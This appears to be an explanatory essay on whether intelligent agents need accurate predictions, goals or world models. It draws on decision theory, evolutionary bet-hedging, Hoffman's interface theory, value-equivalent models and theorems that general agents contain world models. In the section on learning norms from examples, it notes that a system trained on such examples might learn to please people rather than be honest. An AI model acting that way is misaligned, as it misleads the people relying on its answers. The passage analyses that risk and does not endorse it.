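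A defender could answer that living things can't have just any preferences. An animal whose body temperature settled wherever the weather took it might not survive long, so we can infer something about a species' preferences from the fact that it exists. Survival does constrain preferences in a way that ordinary utility theory doesn't, but it leaves plenty of room for variation, since people survive with all sorts of tastes and ambitions. It constrains artificial systems even less, because an engineer can write any preferred distribution into a program.

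Preferences can pass for predictions because an expected cost is a probability multiplied by a cost. Suppose Carl minds getting wet only as much as Omar does, but thinks the chance of rain is 0.75. His expected cost without an umbrella is 0.75 × 2 = 1.5, the same as Ruth's, so he takes one too. From this choice alone, we can't tell whether he is gloomy about the weather or hates getting wet. More generally, if an agent chooses the action a that maximises

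Σ p(s) u(a, s)

we can replace its probabilities p with any others p′ that are never zero, and replace its utilities with u′(a, s) = u(a, s) × p(s)/p′(s). Each product stays the same, so the agent makes the same choices. This is the equivalence between priors and losses. It means that one set of choices can fit many combinations of beliefs and preferences.

We can tell the combinations apart by scoring each person's forecasts. If it rains on 30% of such days, Ruth's average log loss is 0.88 bits and Carl's is 1.52. Carl has a false belief that evidence could correct, whereas Ruth only dislikes getting wet. This difference is a good reason to keep beliefs and preferences separate, even where a single set of probabilities could reproduce the same behaviour.

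### Taking norms from examples

Another proposal replaces the goal with examples of the right thing to do. The system predicts how the examples would continue in a new situation, and then acts on the prediction. Common-law judges do something similar when they decide a case by following earlier ones instead of a written statute. If A is a record of good behaviour and B is a possible continuation, Solomonoff's method gives B the probability

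M(AB)/M(A)

where M is Solomonoff's total weight for the data in brackets. The system favours continuations that score well.

Choosing actions by predicting how a record of behaviour would continue avoids having to write down a goal, which people may get wrong. A system told to maximise paperclips would always rank more paperclips above fewer, but turning a city into paperclips would be a very unlikely continuation of a record of ordinary factory work. Supervised fine-tuning works in a similar way.

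However, nothing in the formula identifies the examples as good. If someone supplied a burglar's diary instead, the same system would commit burglaries. The choice of examples therefore sets the system's goal, as a utility function did before. This may be easier to get right, because people can often recognise decent behaviour without being able to define it. But examples can fit more than one rule. If every honest answer in the record also pleased the person who asked, the system might learn either to be honest or to please people, and the difference would appear only when the two conflicted.

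### Agents that predict their own actions

AIXI predicts its environment but treats its own actions as coming from outside that environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that predicts both its environment and its own actions. The agent considers many possible "universes", each of which generates the agent's actions and observations, and gives more weight to the simpler ones. The researchers include Hutter, who invented AIXI, and Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, who defend the broad view that intelligence is prediction.

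Predicting its own actions helps the agent when it meets others like itself. Suppose two copies of a program play a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. If each copy treats the other's choice as independent, both will defect, because defecting earns more points whatever the other does, and each will get 1. The self-predicting agent treats its own choice as evidence about what its copy will do. If it cooperates, its copy very likely will too, and each will get 3, whereas if it defects, it will probably get 1. It therefore cooperates, although its reward function hasn't changed.

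Meulemans and colleagues build their theory around self-prediction but keep reward as a separate ingredient. Their agent's model forecasts the agent's own next action, but when they define its best response, they replace that forecast with the policy that has the highest expected reward. The agent could instead have done without a goal by simply doing whatever it forecast. Agüera y Arcas and Manyika's account of reaching for a cup suggests something like this.

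Like AIXI, the agent is incomputable. Its guarantees also require all the agents to use the same oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that use the oracle. Meulemans and colleagues draw parallels with current AI models that predict both actions and observations, but say it is an open problem whether such models can approximate the theory's predictions.

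### Why good prediction needs choices

Goals also affect how well a system predicts. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that predicting the physical world can require new theories, and that testing those theories takes planning. Researchers halfway through building an experiment may realise they need stronger magnets and have to change course. Even thinking involves choices about what to consider first and which methods to use. The stock market, which Yudkowsky and Soares give as an example of a good predictor, owes its accuracy to traders who can get rich by correcting its mistakes.

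An agent's goals also determine which predictions are worth improving. With a perfect forecast, Ruth and Omar would each carry an umbrella only on the 30% of days when it rained, for an average loss of 0.3. Without one, Ruth's average loss is 1 and Omar's is 0.6, so the forecast is worth 0.7 to Ruth and 0.3 to Omar. If it costs 0.5, only Ruth should buy it, and she will then predict the weather better than Omar. The claim that good predictors converge assumes they have the same information, but agents with different goals have reasons to collect different information.

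A system whose only goal was accuracy would still have to decide which questions matter, since it could spend its time predicting rain or counting the pebbles on a beach. In pretraining, developers make this decision for the model when they choose the text.

An agent that chooses its own observations can also get stuck with false beliefs. Meulemans and colleagues discuss "dogmatic" beliefs, such as the belief that any change from the agent's current policy would be catastrophic. An agent that believes this never tries anything else, so it never finds out that it is wrong. The problem can be even worse for an agent that predicts its own actions, because it may take a change in its own policy as evidence that it lives in a universe with little reward. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any deterministic policy and environment, some dogmatic beliefs make that policy the agent's best response.

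Such an agent could have excellent log loss. It might correctly predict everything it observes, because its false beliefs concern only the results of actions it never takes. Trying actions at random could correct those beliefs, but some of those actions might disable the agent permanently.

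## When accurate prediction improves fitness

A fitness function scores only a system's behaviour, so selection favours accurate beliefs only when they lead to better behaviour. In some situations every gain in accuracy raises fitness by an amount we can calculate, while in others even a large gain has no effect.

### Betting on the weather

Suppose an annual plant grows where 80% of years are wet and 20% are dry, in random order. It makes two types of seed. In a wet year, each wet-type seed leaves two descendants and each dry-type seed leaves none. In a dry year, the reverse is true. Because all the seeds face the same weather, a lineage that made only wet-type seeds would double every wet year and die out in the first dry one. To survive both kinds of year, a lineage has to make some of each type.

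If a share x of the seeds are wet-type, the lineage multiplies by 2x in a wet year and by 2(1 − x) in a dry one. Its average growth, in doublings (or bits) per year, is

G = 0.8 log₂(2x) + 0.2 log₂(2(1 − x))

| Share of wet-type seeds | Growth per year, in bits | Descendants of one seed after 80 wet and 20 dry years |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1 |
| 60% | 0.15 | about 25,000 |
| 80% | 0.28 | about 230 million |
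| 95% | 0.08 | about 200 |
| 100% | minus infinity | none |

The best share of wet-type seeds equals the probability of a wet year. Bergstrom and Lachmann (2018), in *The fitness value of information*, prove this for a model of the same kind. The mathematics comes from gambling. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, imagined a gambler who gets tips about baseball games over an unreliable private wire and bets at even money. If the tips are right 80% of the time, betting everything on each game gives the highest average winnings, but he is sure to go broke eventually. His money grows fastest in the long run, by the same 0.28 bits per bet, if he bets 60% of it each time.

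This growth rate is log loss in another form. Since log₂(2x) = 1 + log₂ x, we can rewrite G as

G = 1 + 0.8 log₂ x + 0.2 log₂(1 − x) = 1 − H(p) − D(p‖x)

where p is the true distribution of wet and dry years and x now stands for the seed shares, read as a forecast. The last two terms add up to the expected log loss, as they did for the rain forecaster. The entropy H(p) is again 0.72 bits, and the divergence D(p‖x) is 0.13 bits when 60% of the seeds are wet-type. Each extra bit of log loss therefore costs the lineage one doubling per year. Selection ranks these lineages in the same order as log loss would rank them as forecasters.

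The plant can do this without a brain because the proportions of its seeds function as a belief. *The Value of Information for Populations in Varying Environments* (2010) says that a population adapted in this way has evolved an "internal model of the environment".

The payoffs don't affect the best proportions. If wet-type seeds left ten descendants instead of two, growth would rise by the same amount for every mixture that includes them, and 80% would still be best. Kelly's gambler can also ignore the odds when he divides his money among all the outcomes, provided the bookmaker takes no cut, though his profit still depends on the odds. *Cell behavior in the face of uncertainty* (2023) shows that his growth rate is the divergence of the bookmaker's probabilities from the true ones minus the divergence of his own, so he makes money whenever his are closer to the truth. Similarly, a lineage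 only needs to be more accurate than its rivals to outgrow them.

Real organisms hedge. *Information and fitness in two-state systems* lists experimental evidence, including bacterial persistence, in which a few cells stay dormant and can survive an antibiotic that kills the rest. This evidence supports the general idea but doesn't establish that the proportions match the probabilities.

### What information is worth

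If a seed could sense the coming weather perfectly and develop into the right type, its lineage would double every year. Growth would rise from 0.28 bits to 1, a gain of 0.72 bits, which is the entropy of the weather. If the seed instead has a cue, such as soil moisture, that is right 90% of the time in both wet and dry years, the cue reduces the average uncertainty about the weather from 0.72 bits to 0.36. The lineage then gains 0.36 bits of growth, which is the mutual information between the cue and the weather.

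Bergstrom and Lachmann define the fitness value of information as the largest loss of fitness that natural selection would favour in exchange for it. A gain of 0.36 bits makes up for losing about 22% of one's offspring. If a moisture sensor provides that gain, selection would favour it when the plant loses 20% of its seeds by having it, but not when it loses 25%. *Ignorance can be evolutionarily beneficial* argues more generally that free information never lowers an organism's reproductive value, but that collecting information carries a fitness penalty.

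### When better predictions change nothing

The exact match between fitness and log loss depends on seeds of the wrong type leaving no descendants. If each left one descendant instead, then under Bergstrom and Lachmann's formula, hedging would be worthwhile only if the probability of a wet year were between 1/3 and 2/3. At 80%, the plant should make only wet-type seeds. A lineage adapted to a probability of 70% would do the same, so its error would not reduce its fitness.

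It also matters that all the seeds share the same weather. If each seed landed in its own random patch of wet or dry ground, close to 80% of wet-type seeds would survive every year and a large lineage would be in no danger of dying out. It should then make only wet-type seeds. Bergstrom and Lachmann leave out risks that strike seeds individually, which they compare to predation, and consider only risks that affect everyone at once, such as drought. Kelly gives a similar exception. A gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings should put the whole dollar on the bet with the highest expected return.

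Many choices are all-or-nothing in this way. Suppose an animal must go either left or right to find food, and the food is on the left 80% of the time. The animal should go left if it thinks the probability that the food is there is above 0.5. Improving its belief from 0.6 to 0.8 lowers its expected log loss by 0.13 bits but doesn't change what it does. Improving the belief from 0.45 to 0.55 lowers the log loss by only slightly more, 0.17 bits, but raises the animal's chance of finding food from 20% to 80%. If this were the only choice the animal made, selection would strongly favour getting to the right side of 0.5 and would then stop improving the belief.

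### Selection as a form of inference

Biologists use the replicator equation to describe how selection changes a population. If type i makes up a share s_i of the population and has fitness f_i, its share in the next generation is

s_i′ = s_i × f_i / f̄

where f̄ is the average fitness. Bayes' rule, which says how evidence E should change the probability of a hypothesis H_i, has the same form:

P(H_i | E) = P(H_i) × P(E | H_i) / P(E)

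A type's share of the population corresponds to the probability of a hypothesis, and its fitness corresponds to the likelihood, the probability that the hypothesis gave to the evidence. *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic* (2009) draws this comparison. *Redefining Fitness* (2025) goes further and proposes that fitness is the likelihood multiplied by a factor that depends on the environment.

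For the plants, the correspondence is exact. Suppose two lineages start in equal numbers, one with 80% wet-type seeds and the other with 60%. In a wet year they multiply by 1.6 and 1.2. A meteorologist thinks the probability of a wet year is either 0.8 or 0.6, and considers both equally likely. After a wet year, the meteorologist multiplies the weights of these hypotheses by 0.8 and 0.6, which is the same ratio as 1.6 to 1.2. After four wet years and one dry one, the 80% lineage makes up 61% of the population, which is also the probability the meteorologist gives the 0.8 hypothesis.

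Evolution is not always a way of discovering truths about the world. The replicator equation describes how shares of a total change when each part grows in proportion to its size. It applies to money in savings accounts with different interest rates, where no inference is involved. *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (2009) shows that Bayesian updating is a special case of the equation, in which a type's fitness doesn't depend on how common the other types are. In nature, fitness often does depend on this, as when a rare disguise works better than a common one.

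The likeness also holds only for selection without mutation in infinitely large populations. According to *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference* (2026), adding mutation gives an equation that no longer has the form of a Bayesian update and corresponds instead to predicting, before any new evidence arrives, how a hidden state will change.

Even where the form fits, it matters what the hypotheses are about. Suppose 1 rustle in 20 is a fox. Rabbits that treat every rustle as a fox waste some energy running away, but they may leave more offspring than rabbits that wait to see. Selection then increases the share of rabbits that act as if a fox is there, although they are wrong 95% of the time. Accurate rabbits that greatly feared foxes would run just as often, so selection on this behaviour alone couldn't favour them. The population has in a sense learned that running pays, but not how common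 foxes are. (Reward can reweight a language model's possible answers by a similar formula.)

### The "Fitness Beats Truth" theorem

The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman and the mathematician Chetan Prakash argue that evolution favours senses that don't show the world as it is. They compare perception to a computer desktop, where a file's icon is useful but doesn't show where the file is stored on the disk. They call this the interface theory of perception.

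The argument relies on resources that are best in moderate amounts. An animal can die of thirst with too little water or drown in too much. Suppose the amount of water in a place ranges from 0 to 100, 50 is ideal, and an animal has only two percepts, red and green. If it sees amounts below 50 as red and amounts above 50 as green, each colour covers good and bad places equally, so the colours don't help it choose. It does better if it sees 25 to 75 as green and everything else as red. But red then covers both drought and flood, so the colours no longer follow the order of the amounts.

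Prakash, Stephens and colleagues (2017), in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, turn this into a contest between two strategies. "Truth" works out which state of the world most probably caused each percept and chooses the percept whose most probable state has the highest fitness. "Fitness-only" averages the fitness of all the possible states, weighted by their probabilities, and chooses the percept with the highest average. In their example, an animal chooses between a red and a green item of food, which could be any of three kinds:

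| Food | How common | Fitness from eating it | Chance it looks red | Chance it looks green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/7 | 20 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| B | 3/7 | 4 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| C | 3/7 | 3 | 1/4 | 3/4 |

Red food is most probably B and green food is most probably C, so Truth chooses red. But a fifth of green food is the very nutritious A, compared with a thirteenth of red food. On average, green food gives 6.6 units of fitness and red food gives 5, so Fitness-only chooses green and drives Truth to extinction.

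Over all possible fitness functions and prior probabilities, the chance that Fitness-only strictly dominates is at least (n − 3)/(n − 1), where n is the number of percepts. This lower bound is 1/3 for 4 percepts and 98% for 101. The theorem applies to a very large population in which both strategies have the same senses, the same prior and full knowledge of the fitness function. The bound comes from counting pairs of choices as if all were equally likely, which is doubtful because both strategies use the same probabilities and fitness function and might agree more often than chance. The theorem also treats fitness functions as arbitrary, but in nature similar amounts of water probably have similar effects.

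"Truth" is an odd name for the losing strategy, because it treats the most probable food as certain. A forecaster who did that would eventually be wrong and have an infinite log loss. Fitness-only uses the correct probabilities of all three foods. So the example shows that an animal shouldn't act on its single best guess, but it doesn't show that accurate probabilities are useless.

Hoffman could reasonably reply that an animal doesn't have to know the probabilities. It could be born liking green food because evolution had eliminated the animals that preferred red. He and his colleagues also don't believe that perception estimates the state of the world. The published version of their paper, *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (2021), adopts that idea only for the sake of argument. Hoffman doesn't think that percepts accurately represent fitness either. In a rejoinder on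 the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, *More on whether evolution really selects for veridical perception* (2019), he describes them as solutions good enough to beat one's competitors.

An inborn liking for green food works only while the animal's needs stay the same. Suppose the animal falls ill, so that food B is worth 10 units and the others nothing. Red food then gives 6.9 units on average and green food gives 2, so the animal should switch to red. It can work this out if it knows how probable each food is, but not if it has only a preference for green. Prakash and colleagues say that their theorem also covers changing fitness functions, since both strategies face the same function at any moment. This is true of an animal that recalculates its averages each time, but it needs the probabilities to do so.

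### Why many goals favour accuracy

*Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a frog whose eggs hatch only in moderately salty water. If the frog sees pools only as good or bad for eggs, very fresh and very salty pools look the same. But the frog also eats fly larvae, and the most nutritious ones live in fresh water. A frog that can tell how salty a pool is can choose a moderately salty one for its eggs and a fresh one when it is hungry.

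Berke and colleagues tested the idea by simulating evolution. Each of 1,000 agents saw each of 11 amounts of a resource as either red or green. An agent had access to the current payoff function and chose the colour with the higher expected payoff, but it couldn't change which amounts looked red. After 100 choices, agents reproduced in proportion to their total payoff, with occasional mutations in which colour they saw for an amount. Berke and colleagues called an agent's perception veridical if all the amounts it saw as one colour were lower than all those it saw as the other.

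With a single payoff function, veridical perception was the most common kind after 1,500 generations in only 8% of simulations. This rose to 12% with 5 functions, over half with 200, and 97% with 2,000. Most agents in the last group divided the range of amounts in the middle. Their perception was accurate only in a very coarse sense, but selection produced it without directly rewarding accuracy.

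The payoff functions in these simulations were smooth curves, so neighbouring amounts usually had similar payoffs. If each amount's payoff were unrelated to its neighbours' payoffs, it's hard to see why selection would favour grouping neighbours together. The result also requires perception to stay the same when goals change. Berke and colleagues point out that visual illusions persist after people learn they are illusions, but they acknowledge that psychologists disagree about how far this extends. If hunger could change what a frog sees, evolution might give the frog a separate interface for each goal.

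Martínez (2019), in *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth*, reaches a similar conclusion with only two contexts. In his reconstruction of Hoffman's model, where a single cue determines how useful a resource is, the best interface strategy scores 0.67 and the best strategy that preserves the order of the amounts scores 0.48. He then models a bark beetle that chooses trees by smell and can see the colour of their bark. One strength of odour is best on dark trees and another on light trees. Here the best order-preserving sense of smell scores 0.66, and the best interface he considers scores 0.44. The interface does better only if the ideal odours for the two kinds of tree are so similar that the colour of the bark hardly matters.

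Many goals can also restore the value of small improvements in probability. The animal that had to go left or right gained nothing from improving its belief from 0.6 to 0.8, because it had only one threshold. Ruth and Omar, who disliked getting wet to different degrees, had thresholds of 0.2 and 0.5 for carrying an umbrella. Now imagine someone who faces many such decisions, with thresholds spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the true probability is p and they believe q, they choose wrongly whenever the threshold t lies between the two, and each mistake costs them the distance from p to t. Their average loss is

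∫ |p − t| dt, taken between q and p, = (p − q)²/2

Any move towards the true probability now reduces the average loss. If the true probability is 0.8, the average loss per decision is 0.02 for a belief of 0.6 and 0.005 for a belief of 0.7. No single decision rewards accuracy for its own sake, but averaging the loss over the whole set of decisions gives a quadratic scoring rule, which is strictly proper, like log loss.

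Dalla Riva, in *Between Interface and Truth*, proves a general result about which distinctions are worth keeping. For a system whose perception stays fixed across tasks, the cost of giving two states of the world the same percept depends on

σ²(w₁, w₂) = E[(f(w₁) − f(w₂))²]

where f(w) is the value of state w for a task, and the average is over all the tasks the system faces. If no task distinguishes the two states, this is zero and merging them is free. Otherwise, a system with enough percepts should keep them apart. With too few percepts, it should keep the distinctions that matter most. Hoffman's result is the case with one task. Dalla Riva's theorem doesn't promise complete truth even with many tasks, since a frog may never need to distinguish two stars. It promises accuracy about whatever makes a difference to the frog.

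### Models that predict only what affects reward

Engineers face the same choice when they build a world model for a reinforcement learning agent. They can train it with log loss to predict the next observation in full. But if a cleaning robot works in a room with a television on, most changes in its camera image are irrelevant to cleaning. A small model could use up its capacity on the television and predict the dirt badly.

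Grimm (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, proposes that a model with limited capacity should represent only what planning requires. Planning uses a value function v, which estimates the future reward from each state. The Bellman update improves this estimate by looking one step ahead:

new v(s) = expected reward now + γ × expected v(next state)

Here γ is a number, usually just below 1, that makes later reward count for slightly less. Two models are value equivalent for a given set of policies and value functions if they produce the same Bellman updates for all of them. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) notes that such a model can omit aspects of the environment that are irrelevant to the task.

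A value-equivalent model can even be false. Suppose a door is equally likely to lead the robot to the kitchen, which has a value of 4, or the hall, which has a value of 6. A model that predicts the door always leads to the study, which has a value of 5, gives the same update as an accurate model if it also predicts the right immediate reward. The false model has infinite log loss on which room comes next, but the robot plans as well with it as with the accurate one.

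The mistake matters if the robot gets a new task in which the kitchen is worth 4, the hall 10 and the study still 5. The true average is now 7, so the false model gives the wrong answer. A model that has to give the right update for every possible value function and policy must get all the probabilities right, because when one room is worth 1 and every other room 0, the expected value is the probability of entering that room. Adding goals rules out more and more wrong models, as it did in Berke and colleagues' simulations.

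Grimm argues that value equivalence helps explain the success of several earlier systems, including MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play Go, chess, shogi and Atari games. MuZero planned with a learned model instead of a simulator that contained the rules. The model predicted rewards, the value of future positions and the moves that MuZero's search would favour. It wasn't trained to predict what the board or screen would look like, so its internal states could leave out anything that didn't help with those three predictions.

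MuZero's training adapted its model to the reward of one game at a time, so the model might have discarded information such as the background colour in an Atari game. Training with log loss on complete observations would have kept more of this information, but it would also have used capacity on details that might never matter. An agent that has to pursue many goals can discard much less, and a recent theorem addresses how much of a world model it must contain.

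## Whether pursuing goals requires a world model

In 1970 two researchers in cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, claimed to have proved that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. Their proof shows much less. More recent theorems come closer to proving the claim because they cover agents that can achieve many goals instead of one.

### The good regulator theorem

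Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, describe a regulator whose action R combines with the state S of a system to determine an outcome Z. For a thermostat, S is the weather, R is how long the heating runs, and Z is the room's temperature. They call regulation successful when the entropy of Z is as low as possible, meaning the outcome is as predictable as possible.

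Suppose a thermostat always gets the room to 20°C on mild days. On cold days it runs the heating at random for either one hour, which gives 18°C, or two hours, which gives 20°C. Always heating for two hours would make the temperature more predictable. In general, moving probability from a rarer outcome to a more common one lowers the entropy, so the best regulators never mix actions that lead to different outcomes. They could still alternate at random between actions with the same outcome, but Conant and Ashby treat that as unnecessary complexity. The simplest of the best regulators therefore always takes the same action in the same state.

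Conant and Ashby call R a model of S when R = h(S) for some function h. They conclude that good regulation requires making models, and that a brain must learn by forming models of its environment if it is to be successful and efficient.

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth writes in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) that the theorem's original paper may have the most misleading title and summary he has ever seen on a math paper. The proof lets the regulator see the system's state directly, so the regulator doesn't have to infer it, and one that merely copied the state would count as a model. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) adds that the best regulator may take the same action in every state. For example, if a room's temperature were most predictable with the heating off all year, a heater that never turned on would count as a model of the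 weather.

*A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* (Thobani, 2024) concludes that such a permissive definition provides no evidence that agents need internal models. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) notes that artificial life researchers have built many systems that perform tasks with no apparent model.

Critics also object that a predictable outcome may be a bad one. A thermostat that reliably heated a room to 350°F would achieve very low entropy. A commenter on Wentworth's post replied that "good regulator" means good at keeping things regular, and that Conant and Ashby never claimed more. Wentworth added that a suitable choice of Z can turn a problem about maximising utility into one about minimising entropy, although he conceded that the 1970 proof doesn't cover the converted problem. The theorem's definition of a model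 is the more serious weakness.

### When an agent has to remember a model

Wentworth repairs the theorem by making the regulator store information before its task is revealed. Suppose Ruth, who takes an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 0.2, reads a long weather report in the morning, writes a short note and throws the report away. If the umbrella is her only decision, the note needs to record only whether the chance is above 0.2. But suppose a friend will later offer her a bet on rain, at odds she can't foresee. For any two probabilities of rain, some odds would make the bet worth taking at one and not at the other, so her note now has to record the probability itself. If she keeps the note as short as possible, it will contain nothing else from the report.

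Wentworth proves this in general for a regulator that meets four conditions:

1. It makes the best possible decisions, measured by expected utility.
2. It gets some information early and some later, and must keep what it needs from the early information.
3. It keeps as little as it can without making its decisions worse.
4. The later information can present many different problems. For any two different beliefs about the system, there is at least one problem on which they lead to different best decisions.

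The information the regulator stores must then be equivalent to the Bayesian probability distribution over the system's states, given the early information. Unlike Conant and Ashby's theorem, this one is about something the regulator stores. But the stored distribution is a world model only if the "state" includes how the system would respond to actions. Otherwise it is a belief about how things are, like Ruth's belief about rain.

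Commenters on Wentworth's post suggested applying the result to neural networks. The training data would be the early information, the weights would be the stored summary, and new inputs would present the later problems. Wentworth broadly agreed, but said that each architecture would need careful treatment. Real training also doesn't find the best possible decisions or minimize what the weights store, so the theorem is at most a rough guide to what a network learns.

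Wentworth wasn't sure whether his treatment of imperfect knowledge would also work for a regulator that minimises entropy. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* proves a version for that case.

### Reading a world model from an agent's choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent is good at achieving many goals, how its environment responds to actions can be approximately worked out from its policy. The proof makes no other assumptions, including about memory.

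Their environment is a controlled Markov process with finitely many states and at least two actions. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. These probabilities never change and don't depend on earlier states or actions. The agent always sees the current state, and it can get from any state to any other through some sequence of actions. The environment defines no reward. The agent receives a goal, and its policy picks each action based on that goal and the history so far.

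A simple goal is to reach a certain state or take a certain action now, at the next step or eventually. A composite goal can combine simple goals in sequence, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher. It can also offer alternatives, such as repairing a machine or telling an engineer that it is broken. The depth n of a goal is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence.

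The agent doesn't have to be perfect. Its failure rate δ limits how far it can fall short of the best possible policy:

agent's chance of success ≥ (1 − δ) × best possible chance of success

This must hold for every composite goal up to depth n. For instance, if δ = 0.2 and the best policy would achieve a goal half the time, the agent must achieve it at least 40% of the time.

Now suppose a robot stands in a hall with a sticky door, and each push has a 0.3 chance of taking it into the kitchen. An experimenter who doesn't know this number gives the robot a goal with two alternatives:

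- beep once, then try the door ten times and get through at most k times
- beep twice, then try the door ten times and get through more than k times

The robot returns to the hall after each attempt and has no time limit. It can't affect how many pushes succeed, so it should choose whichever alternative is more likely.

| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k successes | Better choice |
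|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | beep twice |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | beep twice |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | beep once |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | beep once |

A perfect robot switches from two beeps to one at k = 3. Richens and colleagues' algorithm subtracts a half from k and divides by the number of attempts, which is 10 here, to get an estimate of 0.25. With 100 attempts, the robot would switch at k = 30 and the estimate would be 0.295. The experimenter only needs to hear the beeps, so the robot never has to touch the door.

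A less competent robot gives a rougher estimate. With δ = 0.5, the robot may choose the worse alternative whenever that alternative is at least half as likely as the better one. Its choice could therefore change at 2, 3 or 4, and the estimate could be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.35.

By repeating the procedure for every state, action and result, the experimenter can recover all the transition probabilities. For a true probability p, the theorem guarantees that

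error ≤ √(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Ten attempts at the door make a goal of depth 21, because each attempt involves two simple goals and the beep adds one. For a perfect robot, the largest possible error is about 0.145 at depth 21 and 0.046 at depth 201. A robot with δ = 0.9 may achieve only a tenth of the best possible success rate, but its largest possible error at depth 201 is about 0.145, the same as a perfect robot's at depth 21. So even an agent that usually fails at long goals must have a fairly accurate model if it meets the condition.

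The agent can still be ignorant of rare events. If the door opened on 1% of pushes, a perfect robot given ten attempts would beep once whatever the value of k, just as it would if the door never opened.

We couldn't separate Ruth's beliefs from her preferences by watching her take an umbrella, but the experimenter set the robot's goal, so the robot's choices reveal probabilities. Richens and colleagues contrast this with planning, which works out a policy from a goal and a world model, and with inverse reinforcement learning, which works out a goal from a policy and a world model.

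### Why looking one step ahead isn't enough

Richens and colleagues' second theorem is about agents that care only about the result of their next action. If such an agent wants to get into the kitchen and pushes the door instead of waiting, we learn that pushing is at least as likely to work as waiting, but not whether it works 3% of the time or 90%.

The proof uses a world in which every action has the same effects, so any policy is optimal whatever the transition probabilities are. Even a perfect record of a one-step agent's choices therefore can't rule out any value for any single transition probability. A longer goal can reveal more because it makes the agent compare combinations of events, such as three successes in ten attempts versus four.

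This fits the earlier result that an agent with one task can plan well using a false but value-equivalent model. Whether an agent needs an accurate world model depends on how many goals it has and how far ahead they extend.

### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tested the method in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on records of between 500 and 10,000 random steps, then used a simpler version of the algorithm to estimate the transition probabilities from the agents' choices. For agents trained on 10,000 steps, the average error fell from 0.066 with goals of depth 10 to 0.034 at depth 50. It then barely changed, reaching 0.031 at depth 600. For agents trained on 500 steps, it fell only from 0.171 to 0.155.

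The remaining error probably arose because the agents had too little data to learn the probabilities exactly. There are 100 combinations of state and action, so 10,000 steps provide about 100 observations of each. If an outcome has a probability of 0.2, an estimate based on 100 observations is typically wrong by about 0.03.

Every agent failed completely at some goals, so δ was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing. The method still worked because the agents did well on average, so the theorem's exact condition may be stricter than necessary.

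But each agent had learned an explicit model of the world and used it to plan. The algorithm used only the agents' choices, so the experiment is good evidence that one can recover a model from behaviour. It doesn't test the more interesting question of whether agents trained without an explicit model learn a world model anyway.

### Randomness, hidden states and simpler goals

The original theorem assumes that the agent never acts at random and always sees the true state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions.

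If an agent's choices involve chance, the experimenter looks for the point at which the agent becomes more likely to choose one alternative than the other. This works only for δ below 0.5, because an agent that tossed a coin for every pair of alternatives would always get at least half the best possible success rate, and its choices would reveal nothing. Below that limit, the estimates improve as the number of attempts grows, but they are less precise. In Cifuentes's example, with a true probability of 0.35, 20 attempts and δ = 0.2, the estimate could be 0.25, 0.30 or 0.35.

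The result for hidden states is more surprising because it covers worlds in which every state looks the same. Even a blindfolded robot can show that it knows its surroundings. If it wanders at random for long enough, it will eventually try the door ten times. It needs knowledge only to choose an alternative at the start, and for that it must know how often the door opens.

Cifuentes calls this somewhat counterintuitive and attributes it to how the goals are defined. They refer to the true states, so the robot can achieve a goal without knowing that it has. If the goals referred only to what the robot observes, and every state looked the same, it could do as well as possible without knowing any transition probabilities. The result might also fail if the robot were penalized for taking too long, because wandering at random would no longer be the best policy. The extension therefore shows that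 the theorem does not require full observation, but we can learn little from it about how real agents with limited senses find their way around.

Cifuentes also shows that the agent can be less general. "At most three successes in ten" is really a long list of alternatives, one for each order in which the successes and failures could occur. His new queries have only two. For example, the robot could choose between one success in one attempt and a run of failures:

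- A perfect robot prefers the success (0.3) to four failures in a row (0.7⁴ = 0.24), so p is at least 0.276.
- It prefers three failures in a row (0.7³ = 0.34) to the success, so p is at most 0.318.

These two choices are enough to place p within a range of about 0.04. The number of goals with two alternatives grows exponentially with depth, whereas the number of all composite goals grows doubly exponentially, so requiring competence only at goals with two alternatives demands much less of the agent. The agent must still handle long sequences that few people would ever ask for. A useful household robot might fail at them because nobody trained it on such tasks.

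### Changing worlds and causal models

An agent may also have to cope with changes in its environment. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent that does nearly as well as possible under a large enough set of such changes must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment, and that a perfect agent's model must be exact. Richens and Everitt also recovered the causal structure of a simulated system from an agent's choices.

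Suppose a sailor decides where to steer by looking at a weather vane. Normally, the sailor only needs to know that the vane and the wind agree. Then someone bolts the vane in place. A sailor who knows that the wind turns the vane will start ignoring it, while one who knows only that they usually agree may sail in the wrong direction. An observer who watched the sailor adapt to changes like this could work out what the sailor knows about causes.

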